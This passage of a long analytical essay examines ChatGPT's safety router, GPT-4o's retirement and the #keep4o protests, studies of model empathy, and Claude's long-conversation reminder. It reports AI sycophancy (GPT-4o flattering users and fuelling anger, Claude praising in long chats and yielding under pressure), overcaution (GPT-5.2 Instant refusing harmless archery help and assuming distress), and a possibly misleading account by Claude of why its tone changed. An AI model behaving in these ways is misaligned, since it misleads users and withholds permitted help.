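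OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so together they make up at most 0.37% of users. If the router is meant to catch all of them and its error rates stay the same, the proportion of correct flags rises to at most 25%.

The calculation treats each person as a single case, but the router works on messages, and signs of crisis are rarer among messages than among people. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. With the same error rates, only about 4% of flagged messages would show such signs. A user who sent 50 ordinary messages in a week, each with an independent 1% risk of a mistaken switch, would have about a 40% chance of at least one.

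The router's mistakes would affect some users more than others. Someone who asks about spreadsheets might never trigger it, while someone who writes fiction about grief or talks fondly to the chatbot might trigger it daily. This would explain how some users could find the router intolerable and others not know it existed.

In a footnote about detecting unsafe conversations, OpenAI wrote that to find a useful share of them, "we have to tolerate some false positives", and compared this to testing for a rare disease. The false positives also make its estimates of distress uncertain, and it warned that these might change materially. If Turley's description was accurate, some of the switches that users considered mistakes were not errors, because a router meant for emotional topics should pick up a complaint about a manager even when the person complaining is well.

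### Testing the accusations

Users were right that the model had changed without a notice in the conversation, but it is less clear whether this broke the law. Lex argues that OpenAI delivered a different product from the one the user had selected, which could be a deceptive trade practice under laws such as the Australian Consumer Law. The argument has some force for a subscriber who picked GPT-4o from a menu and unknowingly got another model's answer. But OpenAI had already announced its plan in a blog post that covered this case. A court would have to decide whether that post was enough when the menu suggested otherwise, and what the customer's contract allowed. Lex cites no ruling against OpenAI, so the Reddit post's claim that the company had been "caught doing illegal" went well beyond the evidence.

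The suspicion that OpenAI switched models to save money doesn't fit the original plan well, because reasoning models produce more text and so normally cost more to run than chat models. Saving money became a more plausible motive once GPT-5 Instant had taken over much of this work, and again when users saw the name of a smaller "mini" model on their replies. But OpenAI doesn't publish what each model costs to run, and it gave speed as its reason for the October change.

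Saving money is a more likely reason for other switches that users could mistake for this one. For example, a mini model takes over when a user reaches the usage limit for GPT-5. In December 2025, OpenAI cut costs by switching models less often. It stopped automatically sending harder questions to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, a change that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented as a saving.

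Some users felt that the router had judged them mentally ill. Lex argued that OpenAI was implicitly labelling everyone it rerouted as a potential crisis case. The router scores a message and doesn't diagnose its author, and OpenAI knew that its detection would pick up many people who were well. But a user who grumbles about work and gets a carefully soothing reply sees only that the chatbot has started treating her as fragile.

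A user in the November discussion made a different complaint, asking why OpenAI was "discriminating against mentally ill & neurodivergent users" who were safe and simply wanted to vent. (Neurodivergent people include those with autism or ADHD.) This complaint is about the router's effects, so OpenAI's good intentions don't answer it. People who use ChatGPT to cope with distress probably send more messages that trigger the router, so they would lose their chosen model more often than other customers. OpenAI has published no figures on the size of this difference.

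Other users protested on X under the slogan "#StopAIPaternalism". Paternalism means restricting people's choices for their own good without their consent. The router fits that description because it overrode users' choice of model, OpenAI said its purpose was to help them, and they couldn't opt out. That doesn't settle whether OpenAI was wrong. Replacing one reply is a small imposition, and most people would accept it for someone planning suicide. It is harder to defend for the much larger number of users who are not in danger, especially if their conversations are emotional enough to trigger the router repeatedly.

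Some paying customers asked for a way to turn the router off. That would have met the objection, but people in a crisis might be among the first to use it. A visible notice of each switch would have avoided this problem and answered the charge of secrecy, though it would have risked embarrassing someone in distress.

### OpenAI's reasons and results

In its September post, OpenAI argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. A week before the post, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company, and GPT-4o already had a reputation for flattering its users. A router let OpenAI keep GPT-4o available while sending the conversations where its failings were most dangerous to other models. Without the router, people attached to GPT-4o might have lost it sooner.

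The results OpenAI published in October compare answers from different models. Mental health experts reviewed more than 1,800 answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5, and automated tests scored GPT-5 before and after the update.

| Subject of the conversation | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, according to experts | Automated score of GPT-5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
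| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

The comparison with GPT-4o matters most for assessing the router, because it indicates what a user in crisis gained from being switched to GPT-5. Experts found an improvement of 39% to 52%, which is substantial. But OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, so the figures don't apply to ordinary use, and the experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also measured whether the answers matched its own guidelines, not whether the people who received them were better off.

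The low initial scores also suggest that switching to GPT-5 was not enough. The August version of GPT-5, which OpenAI used as its baseline, gave the desired answer in barely a quarter of the hardest conversations about psychosis and mania. This helps explain why OpenAI planned to use reasoning models at first and moved to GPT-5 Instant only after retraining it.

OpenAI and its critics may have been describing the same replies to emotionally reliant users. In OpenAI's example, a user says that they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them and replies, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." OpenAI considers this a good answer because it encourages contact with other people. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth could read it as a polite rejection from a different model that they hadn't asked for.

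OpenAI's October estimates count people whose conversations contain signs of distress or attachment. They don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress or made anyone worse. The Decoder misunderstood them in its report on the November discussion, writing that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT negatively affects well over a million people a week.

### Routing in late 2026

OpenAI has kept the safety router while ending much of the automatic switching it grew out of. On 14 September 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would no longer automatically move Plus and Pro subscribers from its instant setting to a reasoning setting. It added in its *ChatGPT release notes* that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", and it repeats this on its help page for the current models. The router can no longer switch users away from GPT-4o, because OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in February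 2026.

OpenAI has also trained its models to handle more of these conversations themselves, using earlier messages and the temporary safety summaries it introduced in May 2026. OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others in its own tests of long conversations where danger emerged gradually. This could reduce the need to switch models mid-conversation, but a summary carried over from an earlier chat is closer to a judgement about the person than a score for a single message was.

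Users still report unannounced model switches. In *Issue: Silent model downgrade / incorrect model routing*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber used browser records, as Lex had, to argue that ChatGPT was replacing the Pro model with a mini version. A reply in a similar thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, said that access to some models could be temporarily limited because of "account activity", a reason unrelated to emotional topics. It said this could happen even to paying customers, and that the team could not give further details about the checks.

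## The retirement of GPT-4o and the complaint that newer models are cold

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Thousands of people had campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to keep it, and many described its successors as cold, robotic or soulless. OpenAI had announced the change in advance, so nobody had to work out from browser data that a different model was answering, and the dispute was about what users had lost.

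### From too agreeable to retired

Less than a year earlier, an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 had made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them against the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had begun to reward answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

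The small group of users who tried the update before its launch seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Users' approval had helped get a harmful update released, so later demands for GPT-4o's warmth don't prove that the warmth was good for people.

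By then, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. People who later asked for "4o" back may have been attached to different versions of it.

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, the older model disappeared from most users' menus without warning. Wu recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression, in a post that received 10,000 upvotes. The change also disrupted how other users worked. Three days after the launch, Sam Altman said the model would return and called the sudden removal of models that people depended on "a mistake". OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers.

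OpenAI gave two weeks' notice of the second removal. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time and preferred its "conversational style and warmth", and that newer models now had improved personality and controls for warmth. It also said that business customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April.

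GPT-4o also remained available to developers, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users used this access to build their own versions. But chatgpt-4o-latest, the developer version that followed ChatGPT's updates, disappeared on 17 February. Wu found that the newest fixed copy OpenAI still offered dated from November 2024, so people who rebuilt their companion on it got an earlier GPT-4o than the one they had been talking to.

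### How many people still used it

OpenAI justified the retirement by writing that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not give the total. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) reworded this as 0.1% of daily users. Quiroz-Gutierrez also used daily users, estimated them at 100 million, and arrived at about 100,000. Platformer had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million the previous August, and 0.1% of that would be 700,000. OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether the percentage refers to daily or weekly users.

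The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because it counts free users, who had not been able to select the model since August. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. A daily count also misses most people who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week. Most users had no choice about moving on, but the figure still supports OpenAI's main point that the vast majority had done so.

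### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first wave of protest. Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers coded all of them. About 13% of the posts expressed practical dependence on GPT-4o and 27% expressed attachment to it. Both figures include the 6% that expressed both. Nearly 60% of the posts fitted none of the ten codes. The distinction between dependence and attachment is also unclear, because the codebook lists one-sided emotional bonds under practical dependence, while the main text treats them as attachment.

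The practical complaints were often about manner as well as ability. One person said GPT-5 kept deflecting blame and ignoring users' emotions, and another answered the claim that it was smarter with "A lot of smart people are assholes." Some of the users who were attached to GPT-4o had named their companion and believed it could exist only on that model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. For this user, moving Rui's instructions and history to another model would not have saved him.

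Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private grief into a protest about rights, using software to search the posts for words about lost choice and words about rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. There was no clear difference in the language of grief and friendship. Nearly all of the difference in rights language came from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which mentioned rights. Posts that used milder terms for the loss of choice mentioned rights no more often than the rest.

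Sixteen posts are weak evidence that people resent losing an option more than they resent a disappointing new product, although the idea is plausible. Lai herself calls the pattern suggestive. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the whole collection, so a handful of people could have produced the pattern. The two sets of words are also close in meaning, since someone who writes that a company has forced a model on her has already begun to complain about her rights.

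Wu followed the movement for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the posts by the reasons and demands they contained. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to sort, 40% contained a reason for keeping GPT-4o and 48% contained a demand. Each post could be counted under up to two reasons and three demands.

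| Content of the post | Share |
|---|---|
| **Reasons, among posts that gave one** | |
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of the replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equal replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11% |
| **Demands, among posts that made one** | |
| Explanations and accountability from OpenAI | 46% |
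| Keeping or restoring access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to interference with the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Control over the choice of model | 20% |
| An end to the stigma attached to its users | 13% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

More posts asked OpenAI to explain itself than asked for GPT-4o back. Interference with the model's behaviour includes the safety router that OpenAI introduced in September. The demand about stigma followed a November post in which an OpenAI employee known as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and said he hoped it "dies soon". Only 2% of posts were mainly about alternatives.

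The coldness of the newer models was therefore only part of the complaint. The style and quality category includes empathy, naturalness and the ability to follow context, and more than two-thirds of the posts that gave a reason mentioned nothing in that category. Giving a new model GPT-4o's tone would have left many of the other complaints unresolved.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons on 200 posts, using one human coder and five AI models. For the six reasons in the table, agreement between the human and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu has not yet done the same check for the sorting of demands. The wide gap between relationships and shared work is probably real, but the order of the four reasons between 25% and 31% could easily change.

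Lai's 27% for attachment and Wu's 37% for relationships are also not comparable, because Lai's figure is a share of all posts and Wu's is a share of only some. Relationships account for 15% of all the posts that Wu's model sorted.

### Why the hashtag cannot show what most users thought

People who write #keep4o usually already want to keep GPT-4o. As on the Replika forums, people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. The mix of reasons in such a sample could look the same whether 1% of users missed the model or half of them did. Wu also left out replies, where much of the disagreement probably took place.

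Even if each of the 6,270 accounts belonged to a different daily user of GPT-4o, they would make up only about 6% of those users on the lower estimate of 100,000 and less than 1% on the higher one. The accounts averaged ten posts each. Because the percentages count posts, someone who posted daily for months affected them far more than someone who posted once.

The posts about GPT-4o's retirement are good evidence of what committed users objected to and when they objected most, which was around the model's final removal. To find out how common the objections were, researchers would have to survey a random sample of ChatGPT users, including those who never post about the retirement.

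### Testing the newer models for empathy

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) examined whether OpenAI's newer models had "lost their empathy", as users claimed. They compared GPT-4o with o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.

A clinical psychologist devised 14 scenarios. Eight were about mental health, including panic attacks, grief and suicidal thoughts, and six were about companionship, such as a user who falls in love with the chatbot. Each scenario had ten prewritten messages in which the user confides in the model, presses it for advice, becomes more dependent on it, and finally brings up a new problem and calms down. Every model went through each scenario five times, producing 210 conversations and 2,100 replies.

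All three models received the same short system prompt, which described them as supportive assistants, not therapists, and instructed them to "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations". An automated judge called EmpathyC then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier conversation into account.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
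| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.115). In the mental health scenarios alone, the differences were statistically significant, but the newer models scored slightly higher. Crisis detection (recognising signs of danger and responding suitably) improved with each model, while advice safety (avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional matters to professionals) got worse.

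Keeman and Keeman express the size of these differences as Cliff's delta. For a conversation picked at random from each model, it is

*δ* = P(newer model scores higher) − P(newer model scores lower)

On crisis detection, GPT-5-mini's conversations scored higher than GPT-4o's more often than they scored lower, by 36 percentage points. On advice safety, GPT-4o led by the same margin. These differences are moderate, but some scenarios showed larger ones. In one where a 17-year-old reveals a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. In the scenario about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.7 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.6.

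Keeman and Keeman conclude that users noticed a change in safety behaviour but mistook it for a loss of empathy. They argue that the newer model was more alert to danger and more willing to give advice.

### Whether users misperceived the change

The first doubt is about the judge, EmpathyC. The researchers disclose that it is a commercial product of Keido Labs, the company Michael Keeman founded. It is built on a language model, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human experts. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which apologetic wording alone could reverse such a judge's preferences about safety. Their detailed scoring rules may reduce the problem, but only a comparison with human ratings could show by how much.

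The empathy score measures whether a reply recognises, validates and reflects the user's feelings. A stock sentence such as "that sounds really hard" does all three, but some people find it hollow. Users who missed GPT-4o often had other qualities in mind, such as humour, playfulness or the sense of talking to someone in particular, and none of the six scores measures these directly.

The test conditions also differed from ChatGPT's in ways that matter for tone. Keeman and Keeman used the developers' interface, without ChatGPT's system prompt, memory of past chats or router. Their short system prompt, which they regarded as neutral, told every model to be warm, which was the quality in dispute. If GPT-4o was warm without being told to be and its successors needed the instruction, the experiment would have hidden the difference. It therefore comes closer to measuring what the models can do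 than how they behave by default, the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor drew in the argument about GPT-4.

Keeman and Keeman also tested somewhat different models from the ones people were arguing about. They chose GPT-5-mini because they considered it the minimum that any free user would get. But the protesters of August 2025 were comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5, and those of early 2026 with GPT-5.2. The larger models might have scored higher or lower. It is also unclear which version of GPT-4o the researchers tested, since they list it only by that name. If they used a fixed copy from 2024, they did not test the version that ChatGPT's users lost.

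The experiment used scripted users, whose next message was the same however the model had answered. A real user may close up, change the subject or ask what is wrong after a cool reply, and may say more after a warm one. Over several weeks, these small reactions shape the relationship. Using a script allows a fair comparison of single replies but removes the process through which people say they grew close to GPT-4o.

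The boundary safety scores suggest that the experiment did not capture this process. GPT-4o averaged 9.91 out of 10 for keeping appropriate limits between a person and an AI, the highest of the three models. Yet Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted a user who mourned the model and wrote that others only said "I love you", while GPT-4o "made me feel it". Either EmpathyC did not measure what created that feeling, or GPT-4o behaved differently in long personal conversations than in ten scripted messages.

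Keeman and Keeman try to explain why users felt a difference that the scores didn't show. They point out that GPT-4o's scores varied more, and suggest that users remembered its occasional striking insights but didn't notice its failures. But the variation was much greater only for crisis detection. For empathy, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5-mini, and part of each figure reflects differences between the 14 scenarios. The spread for o4-mini was wider still, at 0.81, but there was no comparable movement to save it. The researchers say this is because developers mostly used that model out of public view, but ChatGPT's subscribers could choose it too, until OpenAI retired it on the same day as GPT-4o.

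The null result is still informative. A rough 95% range for the difference in empathy between GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √((0.73² + 0.63²) / 70) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.23

GPT-5-mini's average was therefore probably no more than about 0.1 points below GPT-4o's, and may have been 0.3 points above it. This calculation treats the 70 conversations per model as independent, although they share 14 scenarios. A large drop in empathy, as EmpathyC measures it, is unlikely. This is evidence against the claims that OpenAI's newer models can't write an empathetic reply and that a model has to become less empathetic to notice a crisis.

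Keeman and Keeman's paper doesn't refute someone who says that ChatGPT became colder towards her. They cite a study in which people rated GPT-4's replies as more empathetic than human ones, partly because of flattery, emojis and generic reassurance. They regard these as misleading surface features. But a person who says that she misses the old model's manner isn't mistaken about the manner, even if it never reflected deeper understanding. Keeman and Keeman did not ask any users. To test whether users misperceived the change, researchers would have to show them unlabelled replies from both models and ask which felt warmer.

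OpenAI also appears to have intended to change how its models relate to people. In October 2025 it added a section to its Model Spec discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. A user who had relied on GPT-4o for affection could have noticed the effect of such a policy and called it coldness. That may be an accurate description of the change, though it leaves out OpenAI's reason, which was to protect people from dependence.

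### From cold to condescending

By early 2026, many users had the opposite complaint about ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, which they said fussed over feelings they didn't have. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* reported that people on Reddit felt "infantilized" when they only wanted information and the model assumed they were panicking and told them to take a breath. Some cancelled their subscriptions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI releases ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and says it’s less “cringe”* compared the model to an overbearing mother.

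OpenAI largely agreed. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement in January, it promised to deal with unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published on 3 March, conceded that GPT-5.2 Instant's tone could feel "cringe" and that the model sometimes made "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". The company said the new model would refuse less often, moralise less before answering, and drop phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

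In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you," though the user hadn't suggested they were broken. GPT-5.3 Instant also reassured the user, although OpenAI presents its reply as going straight to the answer. It opened by saying that many people struggle with dating there and that there usually isn't anything wrong with them, later added that the user might not be the problem, and closed by calling the difficulty "Not a personal failure." Unlike the older model's opening, however, its opening didn't address the user as someone in need of comfort.

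In another example, a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant said it couldn't help anyone hit a real target at long range, offered general physics and made-up numbers instead, and asked whether the question was for a story or for real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help and asked for the weight of the bow and the speed of the arrow. The earlier reply partly complied and was open about what it left out, but OpenAI now presented it as an example of a tiresome preamble. Because the new model dropped both the restriction and the explanation, the example can't show whether users object to being told about a limit or to the limit itself when the question is harmless.

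OpenAI chose these examples itself. It gave percentages for the new model's improvement in factual accuracy but none for its refusals or tone, so outsiders can't tell how much either changed.

The therapeutic tone may have come from the effort to detect distress. A model trained to detect faint signs of a crisis will sometimes find them in an ordinary question, as the router did, and then comfort someone who is fine. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this explanation, and the tone could also have come from training on answers that human raters found kind. EmpathyC would probably have missed the problem in either case, because a judge that rewards validation is likely to give "You're not broken" a good mark whether or not the user felt broken.

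This also suggests how the same model could seem both cold and overbearing. GPT-4o's admirers wanted a companion that knew them. A stock phrase for calming strangers uses emotional words but is impersonal, and it can make a person feel handled. Someone who only wanted dating advice would find the same phrase intrusive.

Some users may have found newer models cold because of clumsy phrasing in their language rather than a lack of emotional support. OpenAI acknowledged in March that ChatGPT's style in languages such as Japanese and Korean could sound "stilted or overly literal".

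Users who said that ChatGPT's manner kept shifting were right. OpenAI's release notes list a change to GPT-5.2 Instant's personality on 22 January, made through the system prompt, and an update on 10 February meant to make its tone "more measured and grounded". GPT-4o's remaining users had to move to a newer model on 13 February, and GPT-5.3 Instant arrived on 3 March. OpenAI wrote at the time that it was trying to keep ChatGPT's personality consistent so that updates would feel familiar. It adjusted the tone again on 16 March to cut teasing offers such as "You'll never believe…", and on 28 May it changed the style of the next default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, to sound more natural.

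## Claude's hidden reminders and its advice to go to sleep

In 2025, people who had long conversations with Claude noticed that it could switch from enthusiasm to criticism from one reply to the next. Some traced the switch to instructions that Anthropic's software had added to the end of their messages, in a block labelled as a "long conversation reminder". In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude kept telling them to go to bed, sometimes in the morning.

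### The wording of the reminder

Users have posted what they present as the full text of the reminder, about 500 words in eight paragraphs. Under these instructions, Claude should not open a reply by calling an idea good or fascinating. It should point out flaws in dubious or unverifiable theories and give honest feedback even when the person hopes for something else. If it notices signs of mania, psychosis, dissociation or a loss of contact with reality, it should say it is concerned and avoid reinforcing any related beliefs. It should also break character if roleplay seems to confuse the person about what Claude is.

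Anthropic's published prompts mention the reminder but don't include its text, so the wording comes from users' copies, which are probably accurate. All eight paragraphs also appear in the Claude Opus 4.1 prompt of 5 August 2025, published in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), and the only difference is one sentence missing from the users' version. Someone could have copied the paragraphs from that prompt and made up the rest, but Anthropic itself described the reminder in its Sonnet 4.5 prompt of 29 September. There, Anthropic told Claude that it "may forget its instructions over long conversations", so a set of reminders might appear at the end of the person's message. Claude was to follow them if they were relevant and otherwise continue normally.

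The reminder therefore at first repeated rules that Claude had already received. Anthropic then dropped the paragraphs about flattery, critical evaluation and honest feedback from Sonnet 4.5's system prompt. If the reminder still included them, Claude would have first received them mid-conversation, which could have made its change of manner more abrupt.

### From a long chat to a colder reply

Suppose a retired teacher spends an evening developing a theory of dreams with Claude. After forty messages, much of Claude's context is its own praise for the theory. Claude tends to continue in the same tone, as Bing Chat did in long conversations, so it will probably praise the next part too.

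Anthropic has measured how hard it is to break this pattern. It had newer models take over, partway through, older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic did not select for conversations that had clearly gone wrong, so some may not have needed correcting. Still, the rates are low for models that Anthropic considered its least sycophantic, and they help explain why it wanted to repeat its instructions late in a chat.

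At some point, Anthropic's software adds the reminder to the teacher's latest message. The company hasn't published how long a conversation must be before this happens, or explained why the reminder goes at the end. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, a guide to a similar feature for developers, suggests a practical reason. Anthropic stores the results of processing the earlier part of a conversation so that it doesn't have to repeat the work. Adding text at the end leaves those results intact, but changing even a sentence of the system prompt, which comes first, makes the stored results for everything after it useless.

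The model now reads the teacher's words and Anthropic's as parts of one message. Labels mark where the reminder begins and ends, but Opus 4.1's published prompt didn't mention the reminder, so Claude could have taken it as the teacher's own request for tougher criticism. In later prompts, Anthropic identifies itself as the source but warns that users can fake these labels, so Claude has to judge by the content. Anthropic promises never to send a reminder that loosens restrictions, so a labelled block calling for more caution is probably genuine.

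In its next reply, Claude calls the theory unverifiable. The teacher sees only her own short message and Claude's sudden loss of interest. From Anthropic's perspective, the mistake was the earlier praise, which the system prompt had ruled out from the beginning. But the reminder mostly repeats the stricter rules. Opus 4.1's prompt also included instructions to use a warm tone in emotional conversations and to read ambiguous requests charitably. Users' copies of the reminder contain neither instruction, though they do mention kindness and compassion. Repeating only some of the rules may have made Claude colder than the full prompt was meant to make it. To find out, someone would have to compare the same conversations with and without the reminder.

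If the teacher asks what happened, she may get a misleading answer. One line in the reminder instructs Claude to present its critiques "as its own opinion", presumably so that it doesn't state them as established fact. But a model that follows this line may tell her that it simply thought about the theory more carefully, without mentioning the added text. This denial would contradict what she had just seen, which is how accusations of gaslighting usually begin.

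### Surveillance and amateur diagnosis

Some users found the reminder's instructions when they opened Claude's written reasoning. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, an opinion piece for designers, Fitzgerald calls this "dehumanizing surveillance" and compares it to overhearing a restaurant manager tell the waiter to stop being friendly and watch table 7 for signs of problems. He also quotes a user whose long conversations all turned into discussions of how annoying the reminders were.

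Fitzgerald's account of the instructions is harsher than the text that users have posted.

| Fitzgerald's description | The posted text |
|---|---|
| Stop acknowledging that users' ideas are valuable | Don't open a reply with praise |
| Look for flaws and errors in their thinking | Point out flaws in dubious claims, respectfully and with kindness |
| Scan them for symptoms of mental illness | Voice concern on noticing such signs, and stay alert for growing detachment from reality |
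| Treat long conversations as suspicious | No such instruction |

The third row comes closest. Anthropic told Claude to stay alert even when a conversation began with "seemingly harmless thinking", so a user who read this in her own chat was right that Claude had been told to look out for illness in people like her. The fourth row is an understandable inference, because the text appeared only in long conversations. "Surveillance" also suggests that someone else is watching, but the posted text has Claude raise its concerns with the user and doesn't mention reporting them to anyone.

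Fitzgerald wants Anthropic to remove the reminder and hide all such mechanisms from users. Hiding them would spare users a distressing paragraph, but users would still get a colder reply and could no longer find out why. The hidden limit in Fable 5 shows how users react when they discover that kind of secret. His other proposal, to build the behaviour into training, is better, because a model that was moderately critical from the first message would not need to change in the fortieth.

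The complaint about amateur diagnosis came mostly from people whose use of Claude looked unusual to outsiders. Mary Vale, who runs Codependent AI with a chatbot persona called Simon, says she was in a vulnerable state when she turned to Claude at three in the morning in September 2025. Claude dropped the persona, suggested that her attachment to it might be a delusion and recommended professional help. "A chatbot is not your psychiatrist and shouldn't play one on TV," she wrote. Other users petitioned Anthropic to remove the reminder, arguing that it harmed people.

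Vale blames the reminder, and the behaviour fits the reminder's paragraphs on roleplay and mental health. But the system prompt at the time contained the same paragraphs, so Claude might have reacted this way without the reminder. Vale also misidentifies the model, which matters for tracing the cause. She names Sonnet 4.5, but she published her original post on 10 September, nearly three weeks before the date of that model's first system prompt.

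The next morning she explained the relationship to Claude, which apologised profusely and agreed that the system had been wrong about her. She considers this a correction, but it could equally be the sycophancy that Anthropic was trying to prevent, since models often abandon sound positions under pressure. Parts of the 2026 article are written in Simon's voice and describe what receiving a reminder is like "from inside", but these descriptions are weak evidence about how the reminder works.

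Vale's account doesn't show whether Claude's concern was justified. Someone who writes to a companion persona at night, upset, may be well or may need help, and Claude had only the text to go by. Anthropic's published reason for such caution is that flattery is especially dangerous when users "might appear to be experiencing disconnection from reality". A chatbot that agrees with everything could strengthen a delusion over hundreds of messages. Anthropic also says it trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found in testing that this could feel excessive, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. In its automated tests, all three 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions.

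### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has kept the reminder but changed the rules around it. On 19 November 2025 it added a sentence to Sonnet 4.5's system prompt stating that reasonable disagreement with Claude is not a sign of detachment from reality. It also told Claude to avoid condescending assumptions about people's judgement. In January 2026 it removed the remark that Claude may forget its instructions and instead described the reminder as helping Claude remember them. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) marks this edit.

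The prompt of 24 July 2026, published in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), still lists the reminder. It adds that Claude is not a psychiatrist and cannot diagnose anyone, which addresses the complaint about amateur diagnosis. It also tells Claude to avoid "recounting or auditing" the conversation or its own earlier behaviour when it raises a concern about someone's mental health. This keeps the reply focused on the person, but someone who asks why Claude has changed may not get an explanation when they most want one.

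These edits were to the system prompt, but the reminder's current wording is unknown. Codependent AI wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic had toned the reminder down considerably after the petition, and that certain words now triggered a gentler version. Its stated sources were public reporting and people who study AI consciousness, not Anthropic.

### "Now go to sleep again"

*Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by mid-May 2026, hundreds of people on Reddit had described Claude advising them to rest. Claude told one user, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight…" Another said that Claude often did this at about 8:30 in the morning, with a promise to continue the next day. The website Glitchwire quotes a user who was only getting started when Claude told them they had "done enough for today." Some people found the advice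 thoughtful, and others annoying.

Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the habit a "bit of a character tic" in a post on X and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. This is the best evidence against the theory that Anthropic deliberately made Claude tell people to go to sleep to protect their health, since a company wouldn't normally want to fix a feature that worked as planned. Such a feature would also need access to the time. Claude gets the date at the start of a conversation, but it may be unable to detect that eight hours have passed between two messages, so it could respond to someone who stops at midnight and returns after breakfast as if they had stayed up all night.

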